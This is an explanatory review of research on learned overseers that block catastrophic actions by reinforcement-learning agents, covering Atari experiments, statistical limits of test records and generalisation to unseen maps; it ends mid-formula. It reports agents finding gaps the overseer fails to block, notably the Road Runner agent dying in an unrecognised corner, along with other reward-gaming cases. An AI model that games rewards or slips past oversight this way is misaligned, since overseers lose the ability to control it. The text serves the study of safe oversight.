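# Can an overseer that imitates human interventions guarantee no serious failures in new situations?

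## How the overseer works and what a guarantee would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a video game, the picture on the screen), picks an action (a joystick move) and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one play of a game. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

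Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, proposed a way to train agents on tasks where some outcomes are unacceptable even once. A human watches the agent and blocks its dangerous actions. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, learns from the human's decisions and then takes over the job. Saunders and colleagues call this learned overseer the Blocker. Whether such an overseer can guarantee that no serious failure gets through in situations missing from its training data depends on how the scheme works and what "guarantee" means.

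### Why the agent normally has to fail first

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as any outcome that the human overseer deems unacceptable at any time, even at the start of training. For a car that is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, while driving too slowly would only be poor performance.

Most of the agents in this literature are model-free, meaning that they estimate how much reward an action brings from what happened when they tried it, without using a model of the world to predict its consequences. Until an agent has driven into a pedestrian, or done something similar, it has no way to learn that this action is worse than the others. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that supported the work, wrote when it presented the scheme that agents "first need to cause a catastrophe" to learn to avoid one. One catastrophe may not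 be enough. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders explained that the agent needs the penalty many times.

A deep reinforcement-learning agent can also forget how to avoid catastrophes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes how this happens. The agent trains a neural network on a store of its experiences. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they make up less and less of that store, the updated network stops discouraging them, and the agent can return to its old behavior. A bigger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the catastrophe. Something therefore has to keep blocking catastrophic actions for as long as the agent keeps learning.

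Saunders and colleagues considered several alternatives to trial and error but thought none of them sufficient at the time. An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, but for many tasks nobody can simulate the people involved accurately. It can start by copying human demonstrations, but small deviations from the human's behaviour may be unsafe, and later training can bring catastrophic behaviour back. An agent with a good model of the world might infer that an action is dangerous without trying it, just as chemists avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to. Saunders and colleagues left that possibility to future work.

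### The scheme, step by step

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the forerunner of the scheme, illustrates the basic method with an agent on a grid where the goal is worth +1 and each lava pit is worth −200. When the agent proposes to step into a pit, the human sends no action to the environment, tells the agent it is still on the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to try that step again without ever touching the lava. In a world this small, a program can store every blocked pair of state and action in a table, and the human can leave once the table contains all the catastrophic pairs. A large world has far too many pairs to list, so Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier.

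Saunders and colleagues built that version with real human overseers. At each step, the human sees the current state *s* and the agent's proposed action *a* before it takes effect. If the action looks safe, it goes through and the agent receives its ordinary reward. If it looks catastrophic, the human sends a safe action *a\** to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty *r\**. Blocking the action prevents the catastrophe, and the penalty trains the agent to propose fewer such actions.

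During the supervised phase, the human watches every action, and the software stores each state-action pair (*s*, *a*) with a label recording whether the human blocked it. The researchers then train a classifier on the labels and test it on held-out data. If it does well, the human leaves and the classifier takes over as overseer, judging every proposed action from then on. It can also oversee a different agent from the one that supplied its training data.

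The human does not need to be good at the task. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders argued that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. However, the human's labels carry little information. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that an intervention marks a behaviour as one that should stop but doesn't specify what should happen instead. The environment must also be slow enough for a person to react, which rules out inherently fast tasks.

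The choice of substitute action matters for safety. Saunders and colleagues did not train their classifier to copy the human's substitutions. In some experiments, they fixed a replacement rule in advance. In another, the overseer removed the blocked action from the available options and made the agent choose again. But the overseer never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move. Under that rule, an action can pass even when the overseer rates every option as dangerous.

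Removing the human is the boldest step, and not every later system includes it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-training method in which a learned program decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand control back, but a human can still take over as an external backstop.

### Setting the threshold

The overseer's network gives each pair of state and action a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the action is more likely to be catastrophic. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the overseer blocks an action. A miss (a false negative) is a catastrophic action that the overseer lets through, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a safe action that it blocks.

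The table uses invented numbers. Suppose the held-back data contain 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are catastrophic and 980 are safe.

| Block if the score exceeds | Misses (out of 20) | False alarms (out of 980) | Share of safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 98 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 392 | 40% |

Every row uses the same network with a different threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and an agent that loses 40% of its safe actions may never learn the task. Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn. How far it has to rise depends on how well the network separates catastrophic actions from safe ones. If some catastrophic actions score lower than many safe ones, no threshold can catch every catastrophic action and still let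 the agent learn.

The zero in the bottom row also covers only twenty actions. A twenty-first catastrophic action with a score of 0.01 would go straight through.

### How the situations change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the overseer trained on and those it later has to judge. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the general case as *P*(*X*, *Y*) in training ≠ *P*(*X*, *Y*) in use, where *X* is the input and *Y* the correct label. Here *X* is a state together with a proposed action, and *Y* is the human's verdict on it. Even if the human's standard stays the same, the overseer will have to judge cases its training did not cover if the agent starts to produce different inputs.

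*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift as separate research problems. The intervention scheme connects them, because exploration under a learned overseer is safe only to the extent that the overseer is robust to distribution shift.

One source of shift is the agent's own progress. At first it sees the opening of a game over and over, but as it improves it reaches later levels, where there may be dangers that the human never had occasion to block. If some situations appear only late in training, Saunders said in *Q&A with William Saunders*, then either the human must watch the whole time or something must detect the new situation and bring the human back. Saunders and colleagues note that this detector must also have no misses, because for every novel catastrophe it has to block the action or make sure that a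 human is watching.

The other source is the agent's search for reward. Suppose a catastrophic action earns a high reward, and the overseer detects it everywhere except in one corner of the screen. The agent is penalised for attempting the action elsewhere but rewarded for it in that corner, so training makes it attempt the action there more often. The agent can discover the corner through random exploration, without any intention to deceive. Saunders and colleagues compare the process to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to err, and they saw it happen in one of their three Atari games.

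This second source seems more damaging to any argument from test results. The held-back data come from the agent's early behaviour, so they contain few or none of the actions that the agent will later favour because the overseer does not block them. Further supervised phases can provide new labels as the situations change, but the agent keeps learning after each one.

### Catastrophes that need foresight

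Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a different action can still prevent it at the last moment. Abel and colleagues give the example of a slow car, which can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second. A fast, heavy car in the same position cannot stop in time, so its collision is not locally avoidable, and an overseer has to step in well before it.

All the catastrophes in the 2017 experiments were locally avoidable, so the human only had to recognise imminent danger. When catastrophes are not locally avoidable, labelling actions correctly is much harder. Pronovost and colleagues show formally that an action may trigger no intervention itself but still lead to states where an intervention is unavoidable. For the fast car, the action to block is pressing the accelerator, perhaps while the road ahead still looks clear.

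Lipton and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with a network they trained to predict catastrophes a set number of steps ahead. When that number was too small, the warnings came only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable, and the network seemed not to help.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People use the word for claims of very different strength, and the later sections name the one they address.

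The weakest claim is that nobody observed a failure during testing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not a guarantee in any rigorous sense, since testers can miss a flaw. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

A stronger claim is a bounded risk, meaning that the probability of failure stays below a stated figure under stated assumptions. In the bottom row of the table, the overseer caught all twenty catastrophic actions, but an overseer with a true miss rate of 14% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above roughly 14%. Even that holds only if the twenty actions are an independent sample of the catastrophic actions still to come, and if the engineer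 fixed the threshold before looking at them. Distribution shift breaks the sampling assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car that completes a million miles without its safety driver stepping in. The inference to future miles fails if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

Small risks also add up. An overseer that misses one catastrophic attempt in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one miss over a thousand independent attempts.

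The strongest guarantee is an exhaustive one, which rules out failure in every possible situation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a verification procedure that considers every state an action could lead to, and approves the action only if each of those states is safe and leaves at least one safe way to continue. The procedure may reject some safe actions, but it never approves an unsafe one. It needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, and according to the paper, the method does not apply where no such model exists.

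"Any possible situation" therefore means any situation that the model covers. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the problem is formulated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and says present methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

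Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety. A system at the first level only encourages a constraint to be met, one at the second meets it with a given probability, and one at the third meets it at all times. The second level corresponds to a bounded risk and the third to an exhaustive guarantee. A clean test record is not one of these levels, because it is evidence about a system rather than a property of it.

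Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as something unacceptable even once. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints for such cases, though these require accurate models and make the system somewhat overcautious. A classifier that copies human decisions has no such model to check its decisions against. Abel and colleagues claim that the design prevents all catastrophes if the classifier can learn the whole class of catastrophic actions. Passing a test without failures cannot show that this condition holds for actions unlike those in the test.

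## What happened in the three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three games for the Atari 2600, a home console whose games are a standard test bed for reinforcement learning. Losing these games harms no one, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe and required the agent to learn without ever causing it. Under the learned overseer, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner they kept causing them, at about a fiftieth of the rate seen without an overseer.

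### The set-up

In each game, the supervised phase took about 4.5 hours. Two of the authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, watched a fresh agent play at reduced speed. The classifier then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

The agents in Pong and Road Runner used A3C, a standard algorithm whose network gives each possible action a probability. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, also a standard algorithm, whose network estimates how much reward each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

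The overseer was a small convolutional network, an image classifier that slides filters across a picture. For Pong it had two layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. The other two games used a somewhat larger version. Its input was the proposed action and a single colour frame of 105 by 80 pixels, which was more detailed than the greyscale images the agents received. A single frame did not show which way anything on the screen was moving.

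| Game | Agent | Stipulated catastrophe | What happens when the overseer blocks | Catastrophes under the learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | None |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move goes through without the shot | None |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent has to choose again | 0.0001 per frame |

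Saunders and colleagues compared these agents with two baselines. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so avoiding them was not trivial. The other baseline, a penalty-only agent, started with the same human blocking. Once the human left, its catastrophic actions were no longer blocked, but they earned a large negative reward. That penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later reward could outweigh it.

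Space Invaders was different because the software clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a few ordinary points could outweigh the penalty. This may partly explain why the plots that Saunders and colleagues published in a shorter 2018 version go up to 180,000 catastrophes for Space Invaders but only 80 for Pong.

In all three games, the penalty-only agents' catastrophe rate fell well below that of the agents with no oversight, but it did not appear to be approaching zero. Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalty-only agents and scored better overall.

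### Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to bat a ball past an opponent. The experiment made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. The ordinary game has no such rule, so this was a toy example. The human's labels included only 120 catastrophic actions, but these were enough for the agent to master the game without entering the zone. Evans, one of the paper's authors, reports no missed catastrophes over ten million frames in the 2017 slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, which include draft text from the paper.

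The draft text also describes what the overseer had learned. The human always blocked the paddle before its distance fell below 20 on the researchers' scale, so the labels contained no frames below 20. On a full game of about a thousand frames, the overseer blocked "down" moves just above 20 and mostly stopped blocking them beyond 23. Below 20, it still blocked every "down" move, though its scores fell as the paddle got lower. It also needlessly blocked most "up" moves there.

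This is a real but mild case of a learned overseer handling situations missing from its training data. The new frames differed from the labelled ones only in the paddle's height, and the right answer was the same on both sides of the gap. The falling scores suggest that the network was less confident the further the frames were from its examples. According to Evans, the overseer was also too cautious, and its false alarms left the blocked agent with a slightly lower score than an agent that only received penalties.

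Saunders and colleagues then tested the same overseer on agents that had not supplied its training data. These included A3C agents with different network designs, a Double DQN agent, and a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the zone in a modified version of the game. The overseer blocked every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents could still master Pong.

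The test with the catastrophe-loving agent is the most demanding of these, but it shows only that the overseer can withstand many attempts of a familiar kind. The agent had received its rewards for entering the zone before the test. In ordinary Pong, getting past the overseer would have earned it nothing, so training did not push it to find a gap. An agent that is rewarded whenever the overseer fails to block it is harder to stop, and the overseer faced one only in Road Runner.

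### How much a clean record proves

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. It also gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an event did not occur in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

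The choice of *n* matters more than detection in Pong, where anyone can see the paddle's position. Ten million frames without a catastrophe would give an upper limit of 0.3 catastrophes per million frames, but most of those frames contained no attempt to enter the zone, so they did not test whether the overseer could catch one.

Counting attempts makes more sense. Saunders and colleagues found that an agent that had mastered Pong attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or roughly 100 times in ten million frames. If the overseer stopped all 100 attempts, the rule puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 3% per attempt. (A figure caption in Evans's slides gives an attempt rate ten times higher, which would lower the limit to 0.3%.) The agent made many more attempts early in training, but those came from the same stage of play as the human's labels, so they are weaker evidence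 about new situations.

Even the 3% applies only to attempts like the ones that occurred. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard ways of evaluating reinforcement-learning agents are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It proposes adversarial testing, in which the tester searches for situations that cause a failure. The Pong record is good evidence that the overseer rarely misses the kind of attempt these agents made, but it can't rule out a failure in a situation that none of them reached.

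### Why the overseer could never leave

In Pong, the penalty-only agent never quite stopped entering the forbidden zone, even after receiving a huge penalty for it. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. A3C picks its actions at random, so it will occasionally pick even a very improbable one. Alternatively, its network may have kept forgetting the danger, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described.

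To tell these apart, the researchers counted how often the agent playing under the learned overseer tried to enter the zone. The overseer blocked these attempts, so the count shows how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without the overseer. The researchers could remove the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and they could prevent forgetting by setting the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network.

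| How the agent picks its action | Network still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the probabilities | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, according to the probabilities | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 (0) |

A rate of 0.012 is about one attempt in 83 episodes. Removing the random draws raised the rate to about one attempt in 13 episodes, but it should have lowered the rate if they were the cause. The rate fell only when the network stopped learning. Saunders and colleagues write that this "strongly suggests" catastrophic forgetting.

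For the agent that always takes its most probable action, the drop from 0.079 to 0 is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The evidence is weaker for the agent that acts at random, where the drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is only about twice its standard error.

The researchers also tracked the probability that the agent's network gave to the catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. According to Evans's slides, it was mostly low but rose periodically until the agent tried the action again and the penalty pushed it back down. The zero in the last row should therefore not be generalized to all frozen agents. If the researchers had frozen the network while the probability was near 0.3, the agent might have attempted the action often.

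Other experiments support this explanation. Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy problem with one dimension and two actions, and a similar one in Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They note that an agent that stores its knowledge in a table never forgets this way, so the problem comes from using a neural network instead. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, a large study, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found that learning one segment of a game often increases the network's prediction errors in other segments. They studied how well agents learn rather than how safely, but the mechanism is the same.

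The learned overseer does not forget its training because the researchers stop training it when the human leaves. Lipton and colleagues kept training their danger-predicting network, but to prevent forgetting they drew half of its training examples from a permanent store of dangerous states. Freezing the overseer is simpler, but it then cannot learn about dangers that appear later.

In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders hopes the agent will eventually stop proposing the blocked actions, at which point it should be safe to deploy. Because of forgetting, the Pong agent did not reach that point while it was still learning. At 0.012 attempts per episode, an agent would make about 120 attempts in 10,000 episodes, and any guarantee requires the overseer to catch every one.

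### Space Invaders

In Space Invaders the agent moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens above. Three barriers protect the cannon from the aliens' fire, and shooting a barrier counted as a catastrophe in the experiment.

The blocking itself caused the first difficulty. Every episode starts with the cannon on the left. When the human blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the human could not label shots at them. Waiting for the agent to get there would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling.

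Saunders and colleagues solved this by alternating the cannon's starting position between left, centre and right during the supervised phase, so that the labels covered all three barriers. They then went back to the normal starting position for the rest of training, and the agent never shot a barrier.

The clean result therefore depended on the researchers noticing a gap in the labels and knowing how to fill it. That was easy here because anyone can count the barriers and the researchers could start the game wherever they liked. In a task where nobody knows the dangers in advance, or can safely place the agent next to one, the same kind of gap would probably remain in the training data. The overseer would then first meet the missing situations after the human had left, which is the case the guarantee would have to cover.

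The agent also had little to gain from shooting the barriers. A player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack the aliens from behind it, but Double DQN did not appear to use this strategy, and blocking it did not lower the agent's score.

### Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote who chases it. The player loses lives mainly by touching the Coyote, which is easy to avoid on Level 1 by running away.

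Dying on Level 1 could still raise the agent's score. If the bird dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the level, and an agent can earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement-learning agents were already known to find this exploit. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) independently reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit "that differs greatly from human play". A perfect overseer would have prevented the exploit by blocking every death on Level 1.

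Saunders and colleagues describe their first full attempt as an "instructive failure". For a long time the overseer seemed to work. Deaths were rare apart from a few spikes. The agent's reward was low during those spikes, so they did not look like the exploit. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed until it was almost as high as with no oversight.

Videos showed that the overseer was still blocking the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from other positions, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the network failed to detect the danger. In preliminary experiments, the agent had already found other ways past an even earlier version of the overseer.

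The timing of the Road Runner failure affects how to interpret the results from the other two games. If the Road Runner experiment had stopped at 15 million frames, it would have shown a low death rate and no sign of the exploit. The clean Pong record covers ten million frames in Evans's account, and the 2018 plots end at about 16 million. Neither period is longer than the one in which the Road Runner overseer appeared to work.

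The researchers then looked for labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the overseer, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

The reason this helped so much is unclear. Correcting labels adds no new situations to the training data, so if the corner was missing before, it was still missing afterwards. The wrong labels may have made the network worse at recognizing danger in general, so that correcting them improved its predictions in unfamiliar positions. Or the agent may not have come across the corner, or something like it, the second time. Saunders and colleagues do not report how many training runs they averaged, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was luck.

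A rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame amounts to about 100 deaths over a million frames, compared with 2,000 under the early overseer and 5,000 with no overseer. Over the 16 million frames the early overseer took to fail, it would amount to 1,600. If deaths occurred independently at this rate, the agent would have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 frames without one, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 50,000. This is a much smaller failure, but it is still a failure for an outcome that nobody should accept even once.

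Some of the remaining deaths may not be due to classifier errors. In Pong the action "up" was always safe, and in Space Invaders not firing was enough. Road Runner has no such move, presumably because the safe direction depends on where the Coyote is. The agent therefore had to choose again after every block, under the rule that the action rated least dangerous is always allowed. That action can still be deadly if the Road Runner is trapped or if the network has scored it wrongly.

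Changing the threshold cannot fix this. Saunders and colleagues do not separate deaths that the overseer failed to recognise from deaths it let through under this rule, so the 0.0001 figure measures the whole system, not just the classifier.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researchers call what the Road Runner agent did a *nearest unblocked strategy*. The entry with that title on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in the field, describes a cycle. A system maximises an objective *U*, and the best option it can find is *X*, which its designers dislike. They add a penalty *P* meant to cover *X*. The system then switches to *X′*, the option most similar to *X* that does not trigger *P*. The designers extend the penalty, and the cycle starts again when the system discovers new options.

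The entry's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy and which thinks of giving them heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. When they have penalised every drug on the list of banned substances, it considers inventing a new one.

In Road Runner, *U* is the game score, *X* is the usual way of dying for extra points, *P* is the overseer's blocks and penalties, and *X′* is dying in the top right corner.

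Arbital lists conditions under which the problem should be expected, and they explain much of why the three games turned out differently. One condition is that the system is searching for something that the blocked option would have provided. In Pong and Space Invaders the catastrophes earned the agent nothing, or nothing that it discovered, so it did not search for a way around the overseer. Another condition is that the set of options is too complicated for anyone to be sure of having covered everything similar to the blocked option. The entry contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a rule against the centre square leaves no other square that is almost the centre. Pong's forbidden zone is nearly as simple, since the paddle can only enter it from above, whereas in Road Runner the bird and the Coyote can meet in many places.

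The scheme failed only in Road Runner, which was also the only game where catastrophes could earn the agent reward. One game is weak evidence, and Road Runner also had more varied catastrophes and a weaker rule for replacing actions. But the scheme failed in the way one would expect from the argument.

Similar things have happened elsewhere. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents later found other flaws in the simulated physics, and the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging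 enemy units, so they let the enemies' shields recover to damage them again. After the designers fixed that, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

Some fixes work without leading to a new exploit. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that earned rewards for seeing new screens in Pokémon Red. It stayed in one spot to watch animated flowers and water. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The stories in the collection were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often fixes work. They do show that failures like the one in Road Runner also happen in other games.

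The Arbital entry argues that training examples are unlikely to solve the problem, because human-labelled examples probably won't cover every way a bad option can vary. It favours a system that uses only approved strategies over one that may do anything not banned. A learned overseer built this way would block every action that does not clearly resemble one the human allowed. It would have stopped the bird in the corner if the network could tell that the corner was unfamiliar, but it would also have blocked a lot of harmless exploration.

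A commenter on the entry objects that a design of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looks so hopeless that sensible developers would not build it. That may be right about the most advanced systems, but the intervention scheme has roughly this form, since the agent maximises its score except where a classifier stops it.

### What the choice of games left out

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that were simple to learn in Pong and Space Invaders, and locally avoidable in all three games. For example, they did not count losing a point in Pong as a catastrophe, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Evans points out that in some Atari games an agent would have to play very well from the start to score points without ever dying, so blocking is unlikely to work there. He suggests that a human could leave a wide safety margin and block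 well before an action becomes dangerous. This might also give the classifier an easier concept to learn, but none of the three experiments tested it on a catastrophe that required foresight.

The catastrophes also had to appear early. In all three games they can happen at the start, so a few hours of watching a beginner produced examples. The draft text in Evans's slides counts any lost life in Road Runner as a catastrophe, while the final paper counts only deaths on Level 1. An overseer trained on early play would have had no examples from Level 2.

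It probably helped that the overseers were two of the paper's authors. They knew what the classifier needed, had agreed on what counted as a catastrophe, and could repair their own labels when something went wrong. They also cleaned the Space Invaders labels by reviewing episodes and checking frames where the classifier disagreed with the human. Even so, their first Road Runner labels contained mistakes, and a twentyfold improvement followed 20 minutes of corrections. People with less knowledge of the system, or less time, might well do worse.

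Saunders and colleagues left Road Runner out of the 2018 version, an extended abstract for a conference on autonomous agents. The results look better there because they cover only Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents caused no catastrophes.

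## Experiments with unseen levels and deliberate attacks

In the Atari experiments, new situations turned up only when an agent happened to reach them. Researchers get clearer evidence if they choose in advance which situations the agent will train on and which new ones it will be tested on. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, training agents on a limited set of maps and testing them on maps they had never seen. Owain Evans, who had worked on the Atari paper, was a co-author.

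These agents were allowed to die during training because it took place in a simulator. They then stopped learning and had one attempt at each new map, where any catastrophe was unacceptable. The experiment therefore tests only whether an agent that avoids a danger on familiar maps will also avoid it on new ones, not whether it can explore safely while learning.

### Lava on unfamiliar maps

Each map was a five-by-five grid with walls, one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earned +1, stepping onto the lava earned −1, and either one ended the episode. An agent that did neither within fifty steps timed out and earned nothing. Kenton and colleagues treated timing out as an acceptable failure and stepping onto the lava as a catastrophe. The agent saw the whole map in the easier version, but in the harder one it saw only the three-by-three area around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

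The agents used DQN, the algorithm that the Double DQN agent in Space Invaders is based on. Each trained for a million episodes on between 1 and 1,000 maps, until it was close to perfect on them. No agent solved all the new maps, and when they failed, they often walked into the lava instead of running out of time. This still happened after training on 1,000 maps.

Kenton and colleagues plot the catastrophe rates but don't give the exact numbers. The axis marks go up to 9% in the main plot and 12% in the appendix, so the worst agents probably hit lava on roughly one new map in ten.

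One remedy they tried was a blocking classifier, which, like the Atari overseer, learned from labelled state-action pairs. On the new maps, it blocked any action it rated more than 50% likely to be catastrophic, and the agent moved on to its next-best action. If the classifier blocked every action, the episode ended.

The overseer can refuse every action on these maps because the agent can stop without any harm. In Road Runner, the overseer always had to let one action through. Refusing every action would not be safe for a car on a motorway, where stopping can cause harm.

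The other main remedy was an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Kenton and colleagues trained nine agents from different random starting points, averaged their estimates of how much reward each action would bring, and took the action with the highest average. In one of their examples, one agent wrongly rates a step into the lava highest, but the other eight outweigh it. The blocking classifier would also have stopped the step.

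Both remedies reduced catastrophes, even with very few training maps, but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier solved fewer new maps than agents without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms. If they are right, it was both missing catastrophes and raising false alarms, and changing its threshold could only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

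The labels in this experiment came from the simulator, not a person, so the experiment does not test how well a classifier imitates human judgment. It does rule out labeling errors as the cause of failure. The Road Runner overseer learned from labels with mistakes in them, but this classifier had accurate labels for a very simple danger and still did not make the agents safe on new maps. Human labels would be unlikely to do better here, because the simulator already recorded correctly which steps ended in lava.

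The new maps also differed from the training maps only in layout, because Kenton and colleagues generated both with the same random process. By then, the agents had stopped learning, so they could not gradually discover which catastrophic actions the classifier failed to block, as the Road Runner agent had.

Later work gives a reason not to stretch results like these to other kinds of novelty. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change between training and use:

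- the state in which the agent starts
- what it observes
- how its policy is put into practice
- how the environment responds
- how the environment hands out reward

In published benchmarks and in their own gridworld experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on the kind of shift, and no method was best for all of them. They conclude that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish good performance under another. An overseer that handled every new lava map would still need separate tests with, for example, a different camera or a slippery floor.

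### A danger that begins five steps earlier

Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a platform game with software-generated levels, where the agent must run and jump past hazards. They trained groups of five agents on 10 to 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Averaging the agents' decisions, which had helped on the lava maps, did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun.

On its blog, the Oxford machine-learning group that ran the experiments blames the delay between a fatal action and its consequence in CoinRun (OATML, 2019). A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air. The agent therefore makes the fatal decision when it jumps, while the lava is still some distance away. On the lava maps, by contrast, the fatal decision and the catastrophe happened in the same step.

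The group also suspects that averaging makes the agent's behaviour incoherent from one step to the next. If some of the agents would jump a gap early and others would take a longer run-up, either plan might work, but switching between them from step to step may land the averaged agent in the lava. The CoinRun agent has momentum, so its earlier moves limit what it can do now, whereas an agent on a grid can freely change its plan at every square.

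None of these experiments directly tests a learned overseer. In July 2019 Kenton and colleagues published a longer version of *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, which reports CoinRun results for ensembles and for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports results for a blocking classifier in CoinRun.

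The classifier from the lava maps would probably have performed poorly in CoinRun. Its labels mark only the action immediately before the catastrophe, and in the workshop paper Kenton and colleagues say that it cannot help with actions that make a catastrophe inevitable many steps later. Such a classifier would learn to block actions when the agent was already falling. To block the jump itself, it would need labels that mark the decision that caused each death. A human overseer might provide these by blocking bad jumps before take-off, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

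### Calling a human when the agents disagree

An ensemble can also help detect new situations. Agents trained from different random starting points tend to give similar estimates in situations that their training covered well. In situations that it covered badly, training doesn't make their estimates match, so a wide spread is a sign that the situation is new. The Atari scheme lacked a way to detect new situations and bring the human back, and disagreement between agents could serve that purpose.

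In the CoinRun experiments, the longer paper combines two quantities into one score:

*U* = *αμ* + *βσ*

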